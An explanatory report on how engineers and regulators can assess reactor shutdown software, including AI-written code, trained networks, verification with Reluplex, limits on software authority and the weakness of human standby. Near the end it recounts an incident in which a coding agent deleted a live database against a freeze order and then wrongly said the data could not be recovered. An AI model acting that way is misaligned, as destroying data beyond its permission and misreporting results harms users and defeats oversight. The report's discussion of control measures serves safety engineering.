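Changing the programming language or the prompt is the easiest way to make versions differ, but it seems to help least. Using models from different suppliers is better, especially if tests show that they fail on different inputs. Each model should get the specification but not another version's code.

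Since the specification is the most dangerous thing the versions share, a plant could have two people write separate specifications and compare them before anyone writes code. Knight and Leveson describe a project that did this with formal specifications and found faults in them. They also mention a project in which one person wrote three specifications, each in a different notation, so only the notation was independent.

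Diversity can also come from using different information. A second shutdown program could monitor temperature with its own sensors, so that a misunderstanding about pressure readings would not affect it. Sizewell B backed up its software with a hard-wired system rather than a second program. In reviews, a person who knows the sensors, an AI reviewer and a machine-checked proof are likely to miss different problems.

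Before relying on any such arrangement, the engineers should list everything the versions share, including the specification, any constants such as `LIMIT`, the compiler, the test data and the program that counts the votes. They should then check each item against something outside the software. For example, a plant engineer can compare `LIMIT` with the pressure vessel's design documents, since a match with another program's copy doesn't show that the value is correct.

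To measure how far two versions fail together, engineers can use the formula from Nogueira and colleagues:

```
expected shared failures = failures of A × failures of B / number of tests
```

Suppose version A of a program fails 40 of 10,000 tests and version B fails 50. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to share 0.2 failures on average. If they actually share 30, B gives the right answer on only 10 of the 40 tests that A fails. The comparison needs a separate way to tell which answers are right, because versions that share a fault agree on the wrong answer.

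The same calculation works for reviewers looking for planted faults. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 50 faults and their misses are independent, they would both miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss the same eight, the second reviewer has caught only two of the 10 faults that the first missed.

These measurements depend on counting failures, and finished safety software may show none. Engineers can measure earlier drafts or use harder tests, but failures in the final versions may not overlap to the same degree. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at the highest levels of reliability. Testing the voted system as a whole doesn't avoid the problem, because one test rig working at Sizewell B's pace would need more than 28 years to support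 a claim of 1 in a million.

An approver should therefore require each version to meet the target of 1 in 1,000 on its own, and treat the vote as extra, unquantified protection. If the versions disagree in operation, the reactor should shut down, and engineers should find out why they disagreed before it restarts. Three versions also mean three programs to review and maintain. For a ten-line program with a complete proof, that effort is probably better spent on the specification and the sensors.

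## Assessing a program that nobody can read

Reviewers and proof tools work on code, so the approver needs another way to assess any part of the program that people can't follow. Engineers call many such programs black boxes, but people can fail to understand a program for quite different reasons.

### Three kinds of opacity

Sometimes the code is readable, but nobody has understood it. A plant might depend on 100,000 lines that dozens of people have patched over thirty years. A language model can create the same situation in weeks if engineers accept its changes faster than they can read them. The remedy is to work through the code. At Darlington, analysts turned about 20,000 lines of finished code into tables, and by the end people knew what it did.

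In other cases people can follow the code, but nobody knows the reasons for it. Suppose the shutdown program sets `LIMIT` to 97, while the plant's documents give 100. Perhaps an engineer who has since retired knew that the sensors read 3 units low, or perhaps he mistyped the number. Somebody who changes it to 100 to match the documents may let the real pressure reach 103. If a language model wrote the line, anyone can ask it for a reason, but the answer may have nothing to do with how the number got there. People can work out this program's behaviour, so it is not opaque in the strict sense, but the missing reason matters when somebody wants to change it.

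A trained neural network has no code of this sort, because its behaviour depends on numbers set in training. The program that runs the network only multiplies and adds these numbers, and it would look the same if the network did something else. Months of reading solved the problem at Darlington but would achieve little here.

| Situation | Can a reader work out the behaviour? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
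| Nobody has understood the code | Yes, with enough time | Analysis, or a rewrite in smaller parts |
| Nobody knows the reasons for the code | Yes | Evidence from outside the program, such as calibration records |
| The program is a trained network | Rarely | Tests, proofs of particular properties, and simple checks on its output |

### Why such programs make people uneasy

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups including students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks of 30 hazards. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, including being involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreaded. People found X-rays more familiar and dreaded them less, although they also involve radiation. The researchers could predict almost perfectly how risky these groups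 would judge each hazard to be from ratings of its dread and deadliness and the groups' own estimates of deaths.

An unreadable program in charge of a reactor was not among the 30 hazards, but it would presumably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Dread alone is a poor reason for the approver to be stricter with the program, because the approver has already allowed for the possibility of a catastrophic accident by requiring no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Unfamiliarity is a better reason for caution if it means that nobody has seen how such programs fail.

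People can also lose trust in a machine after watching it work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants predicted how well business students had done, and a statistical formula made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the formula's predictions next to the true results. Others saw the results of their own predictions, of both, or of neither. Everyone then chose whether the formula's next ten predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

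People who had seen the formula's predictions chose it less often, although it was more accurate than people in all five experiments. When the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the formula's. Of the participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the formula do better, and as a group they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. (In one experiment, this difference was not statistically clear among those who had seen the formula win.)

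Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the formula at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen only the formula's predictions rated it at 2.49. People's confidence in themselves was 2.70 without feedback and 2.47 after seeing their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive a human mistake more readily than the same mistake by an algorithm.

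It can be sensible to lose confidence in a shutdown function after one error. Predictions of a student's success are always a little off, so one more error is little reason to distrust their source. But a program that just meets the target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands has only about a 10% chance of failing in its first 100 demands. If it fails that early, engineers should doubt that it meets the target, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

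Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

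```
weight on advice = (second guess - first guess) / (advice - first guess)
```

People gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 to advice labelled as other people's. A weight of 0.45 means that somebody who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would change the guess to 152, moving 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice. People also preferred advice labelled as an algorithm's when they predicted the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

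In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. Only 66% chose it over their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms may be overconfidence in one's own judgment. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. Experience therefore doesn't necessarily make an approver better at using such advice.

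The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the formula perform also preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them sharply when they see it make errors. One group in the 2015 experiments expected the formula to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

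Logg and colleagues told participants almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, so opacity alone doesn't always put people off. Evidence of good performance can also overcome reluctance. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed medical studies in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) and found that people clearly preferred the AI provider when they knew it had outperformed the human one.

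### The illusion of understanding people

People may be uneasy about opaque programs partly because they overestimate how well they understand human judgment. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked some people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a judge assesses whether a defendant will reoffend, and asked others the same about an algorithm. Half of the participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding. Separate experiments covered recruiters and radiologists, with about 400 people in each.

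| Decision-maker | Understanding of the human | Understanding of the algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who had to explain the process rated their understanding of both lower, but the drop was larger for the human. Most of the supposed advantage in understanding the human was therefore an illusion, though some of it remained for recruiters.

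Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person would do it similarly. In a further experiment, people's understanding of their own approach correlated more strongly with their claimed understanding of a judge (0.76) than of an algorithm (0.48). When the researchers first asked people to list ways they differed from a radiologist, the drop in claimed understanding after explaining shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report a similar illusion about medical decisions from five experiments with 2,699 people in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*.

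These participants were members of the public rating jobs they did not do, and an engineer may understand a colleague's shutdown code far better than the participants understood a judge. But the engineer can make the same mistake by assuming that the colleague thought about broken cables because any sensible person would. Checking for this mistake takes little effort if someone asks for a detailed explanation, as in the ownership test for changes to the shutdown program.

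Bonezzi and colleagues argue that demanding more transparency from an accurate algorithm than from less accurate people may harm society. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. For a reactor, that evidence would have to cover rare emergencies as well as normal operation.

### What people lose when they can't read the program

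Suppose a company trains a small network to make the shutdown decision, using simulated accidents in which all four pressure readings rise together. The limit is 100. Training could easily produce a network that follows the average:

| Four readings | Rule in the specification | Network that follows the average |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | run | runs |
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | shut down | shuts down |
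| 120, 120, 20, 20 | shut down | runs |

The network matches the specification in every simulated accident, so it could pass 2,995 of them in a row. That would support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 for accidents in which all four readings rise together, but it wouldn't support any claim about stuck sensors. In the third row, two sensors stick at 20, which brings the average down to 70 while the real pressure is 120.

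A programmer could make the same mistake, and the test results would look the same. But someone reading the code would see that it averages the four readings, and could work out what happens when two sensors stick. People who make claims about untested conditions need a reason to expect the same behaviour there. For ordinary code, that reason can come from reading or from a proof, and for equipment such as valves it can come from physics. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the difficulty with networks: developers train and test them on a finite set of inputs and then expect them to do well on new ones.

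Engineers can't check an opaque program by reading it, but they can still gather other evidence, such as test results. If they think of stuck sensors, they can include them in the tests and find the fault in the network too. Being unable to read the program matters most for cases that nobody thought of, which someone reading the code might notice.

Being able to see how a program works doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find its errors, since they still have to check the right cases. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see how a simple model worked were better at simulating its predictions but worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

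A network is also harder to repair. An engineer can fix `votes > 2` by changing one line, then repeat the proof to confirm that the program follows the voting rule in every case. A network that averages its readings needs new training, perhaps with examples of stuck sensors, and training changes many numbers. Retraining might fix the case in the third row but break another that used to work. Strictly, the test count restarts after either repair, but with the network the engineers have less evidence besides tests about what has changed.

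The same problem would affect an accident investigation. If the plant had recorded the readings, investigators could rerun the frozen network on them and get the same decision. They could also vary one reading at a time and learn that the two low ones had prevented the shutdown. But they would have to infer the general rule from such trials. If they could read `votes > 2` in the code, they would know at once which other situations were dangerous, and could warn every plant using the same program.

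### People and medicines are opaque too

Society already relies on many things that nobody fully understands. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used this point to argue against demands for explainable AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. A reactor operator can't fully explain his own decisions, and nobody can inspect his brain for a fault. On this view, the approver should judge the network by how well it performs and doesn't need to know how it works.

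The objection is a good one against anyone who rejects every unreadable program on principle. It is weaker for a shutdown function, partly because the standards of success differ. A medicine that helps nine patients in ten can be very useful, but a shutdown system that works nine times in ten is unacceptable. Doctors can also watch most patients and stop the treatment if something goes wrong, while a shutdown program may run for ten years before it is first needed.

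People also know more about how other people fail. An operator may be tired, misread a dial or freeze in an emergency, and engineers have designed plant procedures around such errors for decades. They know far less about which unusual readings will mislead a particular network.

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can predict a person's failures better than a neural network's. They had 119 students play a simple video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The students then watched between half and three-quarters of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. Some landings were by a person and others by a neural network, and the researchers had adjusted the game so that both succeeded about equally often. The table shows how often the students guessed correctly, where chance would give 50%.

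| Landings | By the network | By the person |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, pilot's identity known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful, pilot's identity known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed, pilot's identity hidden | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Successful, pilot's identity hidden | 58.6% | 65.6% |

The students were probably worse at predicting the network than at predicting people because the network flew strangely. It tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground between them, while people usually steadied the craft above the landing area first. Prejudice against AI can't explain the gap, because it was there even when students did not know who was flying. The students also did not notice that their predictions were worse for the network. A plant operator who failed to notice the same problem would intervene too late and feel no less confident.

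The experiment by Kandul and colleagues modestly supports the reply to London. The students got no feedback on their guesses, so they had little chance to learn how the network failed. People who worked with it for years might learn to predict it as well as they predict people. A network that made a thousand recorded decisions a day could also build up a failure record faster than any operator. The pressure shutdown can't benefit much from this, because it rarely has to act.

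### An essay that compares AI to a nuclear reactor

*AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*, an entry in a contest for public writing on AI safety, presents the worry about unreadable programs in a way many people find persuasive. It describes trained models as software that is remarkably capable and terribly unreliable. An automatic process adjusts their numbers until they do well on examples, and nobody can then review, test, check or patch the result as they would ordinary code.

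The essay's main example is a vacuum-cleaning robot. Its developers reward it for collecting dust, and in training it cleans the floor. In a real home it knocks over potted plants and vacuums up the soil, because it has learned to fill its bag. The developers could retrain it with potted plants, but they would not know what else they had left out. The network that averages four pressures has the same kind of fault. Both systems behaved well in training only because it never included a situation that would have exposed the fault.

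The author moves easily between trained models and software in general. For the approver, it matters a great deal which of them is in the plant:

| Claim in the essay | Trained network | Ordinary code written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can review it | Largely true | False for ten lines, but true in practice if there is more code than people can read |
| Nobody can test it for bugs | False, though the tests cover only conditions like those tested | False |
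| Nobody can check that it is valid | Too strong, since people have proved some properties of some networks | False |
| Nobody can patch it | Too strong, but retraining may change other behaviour | False |
| Unfamiliar inputs have unpredictable results | Often true | A reader can usually work out the result |
| Training rewards a stand-in for the real goal | True | True of the model that wrote the code, which may have produced something that only passes the tests |

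The last row matters most for AI-written code. The essay's criticisms apply to the model, which does not run in the plant. If the model writes code that only passes the tests, reviewers can find the fault by reading the code or trying to prove it correct. The essay therefore gives good reason not to install the model itself as the controller, but little reason to reject code that people have read and proved correct.

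The author contrasts the AI industry with nuclear reactors, which engineers build on well-understood theory and test to extremes. This is fair for much of the physics, but the human-written software at Darlington and Sizewell B never came with the kind of guarantee that the contrast might suggest.

The author also compares an advanced AI that escapes human control to the Chernobyl disaster, since both could do enormous harm without intent. The comparison concerns systems that can act widely in the world. A frozen network that receives four numbers and returns "stop" or "continue" can't escape human control, though a wrong answer from it can still cause a disaster.

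### ACAS Xu: an unreadable program with proved properties

A prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, is a well-known counterexample to the essay's claim that nobody can check a trained model. Its neural networks take in facts such as another aircraft's distance, direction and speed, and score each possible instruction, from no action to a strong turn left or right. People can't find the rules of the air by reading the networks' numbers. But *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool, also called Reluplex, that could prove some properties of these networks for every input in a given range.

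The method relies on the simple structure of the networks. Most of a network's work is multiplication and addition, which established tools can handle. The difficulty comes from small units called ReLUs, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The averaging network for the pressure shutdown needs only one:

```
average = (p1 + p2 + p3 + p4) / 4
output  = max(0, average - 100)
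shut down if output > 0
```

To prove that this network shuts the reactor down whenever the first two readings are above 100, the tool searches for a counterexample. It looks for readings between 0 and 200 where `p1` and `p2` are above 100 but `output` is zero. The ReLU leaves two cases:

```
average above 100:        output is above zero     ->  no counterexample
average 100 or below:     output is zero           ->  120, 120, 20, 20
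```

The second case contains a counterexample, so the property is false, and the engineers learn about stuck sensors, which they had not considered. If neither case had contained a counterexample, the property would have been proved.

A network with 300 ReLUs, the size of each ACAS Xu network, has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limited earlier tools. Reluplex avoids most of the cases by postponing them. It first solves the ordinary arithmetic, temporarily letting the ReLUs give inconsistent values. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and divides a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs don't resolve them. It could therefore handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

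Reluplex proved, for example, that an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of inputs in the range that defines "close" and "approaching from the left", which no amount of testing could do.

Other attempts produced counterexamples or ran out of time. The proofs cover only the properties that people wrote down, each for a limited range of inputs, so they don't show that the advice is right everywhere. They also don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and what advice follows a second later.

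*DeepSafe* calls the tool's method sound and complete, meaning that it never accepts a false property and, given enough time, always reaches an answer. That is true of the mathematical procedure, but the tool uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle make it miss a counterexample. Its results are therefore less certain than a Lean proof that a small kernel has checked.

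These methods are still limited in 2026. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and still cites ACAS Xu as a sign that the method could work on real systems. Other tools can handle larger networks, but they mostly prove narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to an image won't change its label. The language models that write code are far larger again, and nobody has a formula for what counts as a correct answer to an arbitrary request.

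A small shutdown network could be verified. Its four sensors form six pairs, so six proofs could show that any two readings above the limit cause a shutdown. Four more could show that the network lets the reactor run when any three readings are at or below the limit. These ten proofs would cover the whole voting rule for valid readings, and it would hardly matter that nobody could read the network. But after all that work, the network would only do what a few lines of ordinary code can do.

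A network would be more useful for a task that nobody can express as a rule, such as recognising a frozen sensor from slight oddities in dozens of other measurements. Without a rule, nobody can write down what the network should do in every case, so a full proof is impossible. A plant that wants such a network can let it add a vote for shutdown but never remove one. The network could then shut down a healthy reactor by mistake, but it could not prevent the ten lines from shutting down a dangerous one.

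## Deciding how much authority software gets in a power plant, and who answers for it

After the review, the proof and the comparisons, the approver has to decide what the software may do without a person's permission. Power plant owners have far fewer chances to notice a wrong decision in time than the owners of most businesses, who can easily correct one. For example, a shop that lets a program set its prices can look at the sales after a week and go back to setting prices by hand.

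The invented reactor needs its pressure shutdown about once in ten years, or four times in a working life of 40 years. Suppose the program fails once in 100 demands, ten times as often as the target allows. The chance that anyone would discover this from real demands is:

```
one plant, 4 demands          = 1 - 0.99^4    = about 4%
twenty plants, 80 demands     = 1 - 0.99^80   = about 55%
```

A payment program with the same failure rate and 10,000 customers a day would fail about 100 times on its first day. Twenty plants that shared their records would still have a 45% chance of recording no failure in 40 years, and any failure they did record would be a plant accident.

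The harm is also permanent, because nobody can restore a burst pressure vessel the way a company restores a database from a backup. A power reactor also stays dangerous after it is switched off, because just after a shutdown its fuel still gives off roughly 6% of its full heat. A program that stopped the reactor correctly but then turned off the cooling pumps could still cause a disaster.

Finally, conditions in a reactor can change too fast for people to respond. Suppose the invented reactor normally runs at a pressure of 70, the shutdown limit is 100 and the vessel bursts at 150. A valve closes by mistake, and the pressure rises by 5 units a second.

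| Seconds after the valve closes | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The pressure reaches 100, and the program signals a shutdown within a twentieth of a second |
| 8 | The control rods are in, and the pressure stops rising at about 110 |
| 16 | Without a shutdown, the vessel bursts |
| 26 | An operator who took 20 seconds to notice the alarm and decide presses the button |

In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the British nuclear regulator, ONR, expects protection against fast accidents to start automatically and to need no human help for about the first half hour.

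### Four degrees of authority

One way to rank software is by how much of its behaviour the approver can't predict when signing off on it. The shutdown program can stop a reactor without permission, but it can do nothing else, and its response to any sequence of inputs is fixed. A chatbot that advises the operators can't move a valve, but nobody knows in advance what it will tell them.

| Degree of authority | Invented example | Evidence needed first | Limit outside the software's reach |
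|---|---|---|---|
| Code written offline and frozen | The ten-line shutdown program | Review, proof, tests and timing measurements on the installed version | Memory the plant's network can't rewrite, and a hard-wired backup |
| Advice to operators | A model that suggests why the pressure is rising | Trials with real operators, including cases where the advice is wrong | No connection to any equipment, and a shutdown that works whatever the operators believe |
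| Control within fixed limits | A controller that adjusts the normal pressure between 60 and 80 | Simulations with failed sensors, and proof that the limits hold | A separate limiting device, and the independent shutdown at 100 |
| An agent that changes the plant or its own code | An agent that opens valves and rewrites the controller | For a safety function, more than anyone can supply at present | Physical separation from all protection equipment |

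The average success rate of software that advises operators can be misleading. Suppose a model is right about 95 incidents in 100, while operators working alone are right about 85. If the operators always follow the model, their average rises to 95. But they might have handled four of the other five incidents correctly without it, and one of those four could be dangerous. Trials should therefore include deliberately wrong advice, to measure how often operators reject it.

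A controller needs a limiter that it can't change. In the example below, the last two lines run on a separate, simple device:

```
every second:
    wanted = controller(readings)
    change = wanted - target, but at most 0.1 up or down
    target = target + change, but never below 60 or above 80
```

The limit on the rate of change matters as much as the range. A controller that jumped between 60 and 80 every second would stay within the range but wear out the valves. With the limit, moving from one end to the other takes at least 200 seconds, which gives the operators some time to react.

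In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) recommend using conventional equipment to limit what an AI component can do. They say people may then be able to trust the whole system without trusting the component. They also state that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. Whoever approves a learned controller should therefore assume that it could output the worst allowed setting at any moment, and check that the plant would stay safe if it did.

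Software with no safety function can still use up the safety margin. In an example from the three regulators, an AI system analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on the turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, the reactor has to shut down more often, and the protection system faces extra demands. Suppose something similar made dangerous pressure rises in the invented reactor happen once in two years instead of once in ten:

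```
before:  0.1 demands a year × 1/1,000 = one failure in 10,000 years
after:   0.5 demands a year × 1/1,000 = one failure in  2,000 years
```

The shutdown program is as good as before, but the plant no longer meets the regulator's limit.

An agent that rewrites its own code undermines most of the evidence from the earlier steps. If it changed its code once a day, it would be about ten versions ahead by the time the engineers finished the ten-day test of the first version. A plant could instead let the agent propose changes, and have people review, prove and install them during a planned stop. The agent would then be writing frozen code, which the approver knows how to assess.

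### Why a person on standby is a weak safeguard

A common proposal for plants is to keep a person in charge who can step in if the software goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this safeguard is weaker than it sounds.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs become harder because the automation usually works.

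Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for years may be clumsy at the controls. Operators also have to take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal running. They also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do that.

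Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

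Bainbridge's most serious point is that if a computer got the job because it considers more measurements, faster, than a person can, the person can't confirm in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. `read_robust` hides a sensor's failure by continuing to report its last good pressure.

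Bainbridge argued from existing research and did not measure how often a standby fails, but newer work is consistent with her argument. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work, and reports that even very accurate systems lead experts to check less, consider fewer explanations and miss more errors when the automation fails. The three regulators warn that operators may stop monitoring an AI system that usually works well, and so stop being an effective backup. They add that operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and recognise when it malfunctions, but can't do this with a black box.

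A person is still useful for slow problems. If the controller drifts over several hours, an operator with an independent gauge can notice and switch to manual control, especially if operators must practise this every month. For fast failures, Bainbridge concluded that a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

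### What AI does in nuclear plants in 2026

Public accounts cover trials more than everyday use, but most of the uses they describe involve data and documents. A typical candidate is a program that looks for anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which regulators, plant operators and technologists studied such a program. Nuclear News also reports that the US Department of Energy has finished a demonstration in which an AI tool from the company Everstar generated one chapter of a reactor licence application. The American regulator, the NRC, is researching the use of machine learning to plan inspections and of language software to analyse event reports and regulations.

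Control by AI is still experimental. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a trial on PUR-1, a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions through a cloud service in Virginia. The researchers began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The system smoothed out small changes in power, and nobody at the reactor had to move a rod by hand.

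The learned model operated within fixed limits, and the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. The laboratory's AI director said that "the safety case is what makes this real". The trial shows that such a connection can work, but it is weak evidence about power stations because PUR-1 is very small. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing* puts its output at enough to run about ten microwave ovens. The laboratory's announcement gives no failure rate and doesn't mention any test of how the learned model coped with a failed sensor.

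Simulators allow many more trials. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) adapts one model to two different reactor simulators and evaluates it over thousands of independent runs. According to the paper, researchers have worked on neural-network control of reactors since at least the 1990s, but they have mostly trained each controller for a single plant and often judged it by how well it followed a single planned course. Thousands of runs are a clear improvement, but they support claims only about conditions the simulator includes.

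Larger trials are planned. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes a future demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor, under a government programme that aims to build nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reports that the project won 60 million dollars over three years in July 2026, the largest award among nearly 300 projects. The programme's plans refer to keeping people in the loop, but cutting operating costs that much would presumably mean having fewer people in the control room, so the human backup could become weaker as the software gains authority.

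### A coding agent that deleted a live database

Ordinary software provides the clearest example of what can happen at the highest degree of authority. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported in public posts that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze, after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it with the platform's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

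Lemkin's freeze existed only as text that the agent processed along with everything else, so it couldn't physically prevent a command. In a power plant, the instruction "Never touch the shutdown system" would have the same weakness, whereas leaving out the cable between the agent and the shutdown system would work whatever the agent computed. Because an agent can also make false statements, as this one did about recovery, operators need a position sensor that doesn't depend on the agent to confirm its report that a valve is closed. Nuclear engineers would recognise Replit's remedy of keeping the agent's workspace apart from the live system.

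The case is weak evidence about frozen code, which can't decide to issue a new command. It also can't establish a failure rate, because it is one incident among a very large number of sessions, and agents have improved since. The setting was much less protected than a nuclear plant, where separate safety equipment would still be working after such a mistake. However, Lemkin got his data back.

People make the same error. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by typing a command on the wrong server, and several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators disabled some of the automatic protection before the explosion. Limits that the software cannot change should therefore also be hard for a tired operator to change.

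### Which rules cover AI-written code

Most of the new rules and guidance concern AI that runs in a plant, so someone approving frozen code that an AI wrote has to work out which rules apply.

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts:

| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
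|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | Region 1: the most flexibility | Region 2: less time to correct a fault |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: thorough checks on every output | Region 4: the AI must work, or sturdier equipment must contain its failure |

The paper never mentions AI-written code, but it gives tools that help design safety systems as an example of region 3. A language model that writes the shutdown program would fit there, because engineers can check the code for as long as they like before installing it. An AI-optimised protection algorithm belongs in region 4. The paper also distinguishes automation, which follows rules set in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations nobody programmed. Its example of automation is reactor protection, and the ten lines would also count as automation, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

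The paper states that it sets no requirements. For region 3, it advises starting from existing standards on software tools and asking whether the tool could introduce a fault or miss one, and whether people can verify its output in another way. Tool qualification already covers these questions. The paper also recommends using the simplest technology that will do the job.

The American regulator commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to study its regulations and more than 500 guides. The study was published in October 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had possible gaps, in eight categories. The largest category was periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides are written for a person doing the work. For safety-related software, the study found the existing guides adequate for AI as well as for other software, though extra guidance might be needed. A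 few regulations would hinder the use of a learned model, such as those that require physics-based calculations of emergency cooling.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation on the follow-up work, lists "software development with AI systems" among the subjects for a general guide. The phrase could mean software written by AI or software that contains it, so it is unclear whether the guide would cover AI-written code. The working group preferred new guidance documents to new regulations, and also ranked doing nothing and relying on industry standards as less desirable. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and assessors both find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

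The NRC says it does not regulate AI as a separate technology and considers only how people use it in activities the agency already regulates. It still describes its framework as generally sufficient. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the new term refers to the same systems, so the change doesn't imply that plants have begun using more powerful ones.

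The OECD exercise dealt only with AI in operation. Its participants wrote a mock safety case for the anomaly detector and discussed it in two workshops. According to Nuclear News, they wanted fixed rules or physics models to confirm the AI's output in high-stakes decisions, and concluded that being able to explain the output is not enough for such uses. They also warned that giving regulators live plant data might shift legal responsibility. For example, a regulator who could see pressure rising might later have to explain why it did not act.

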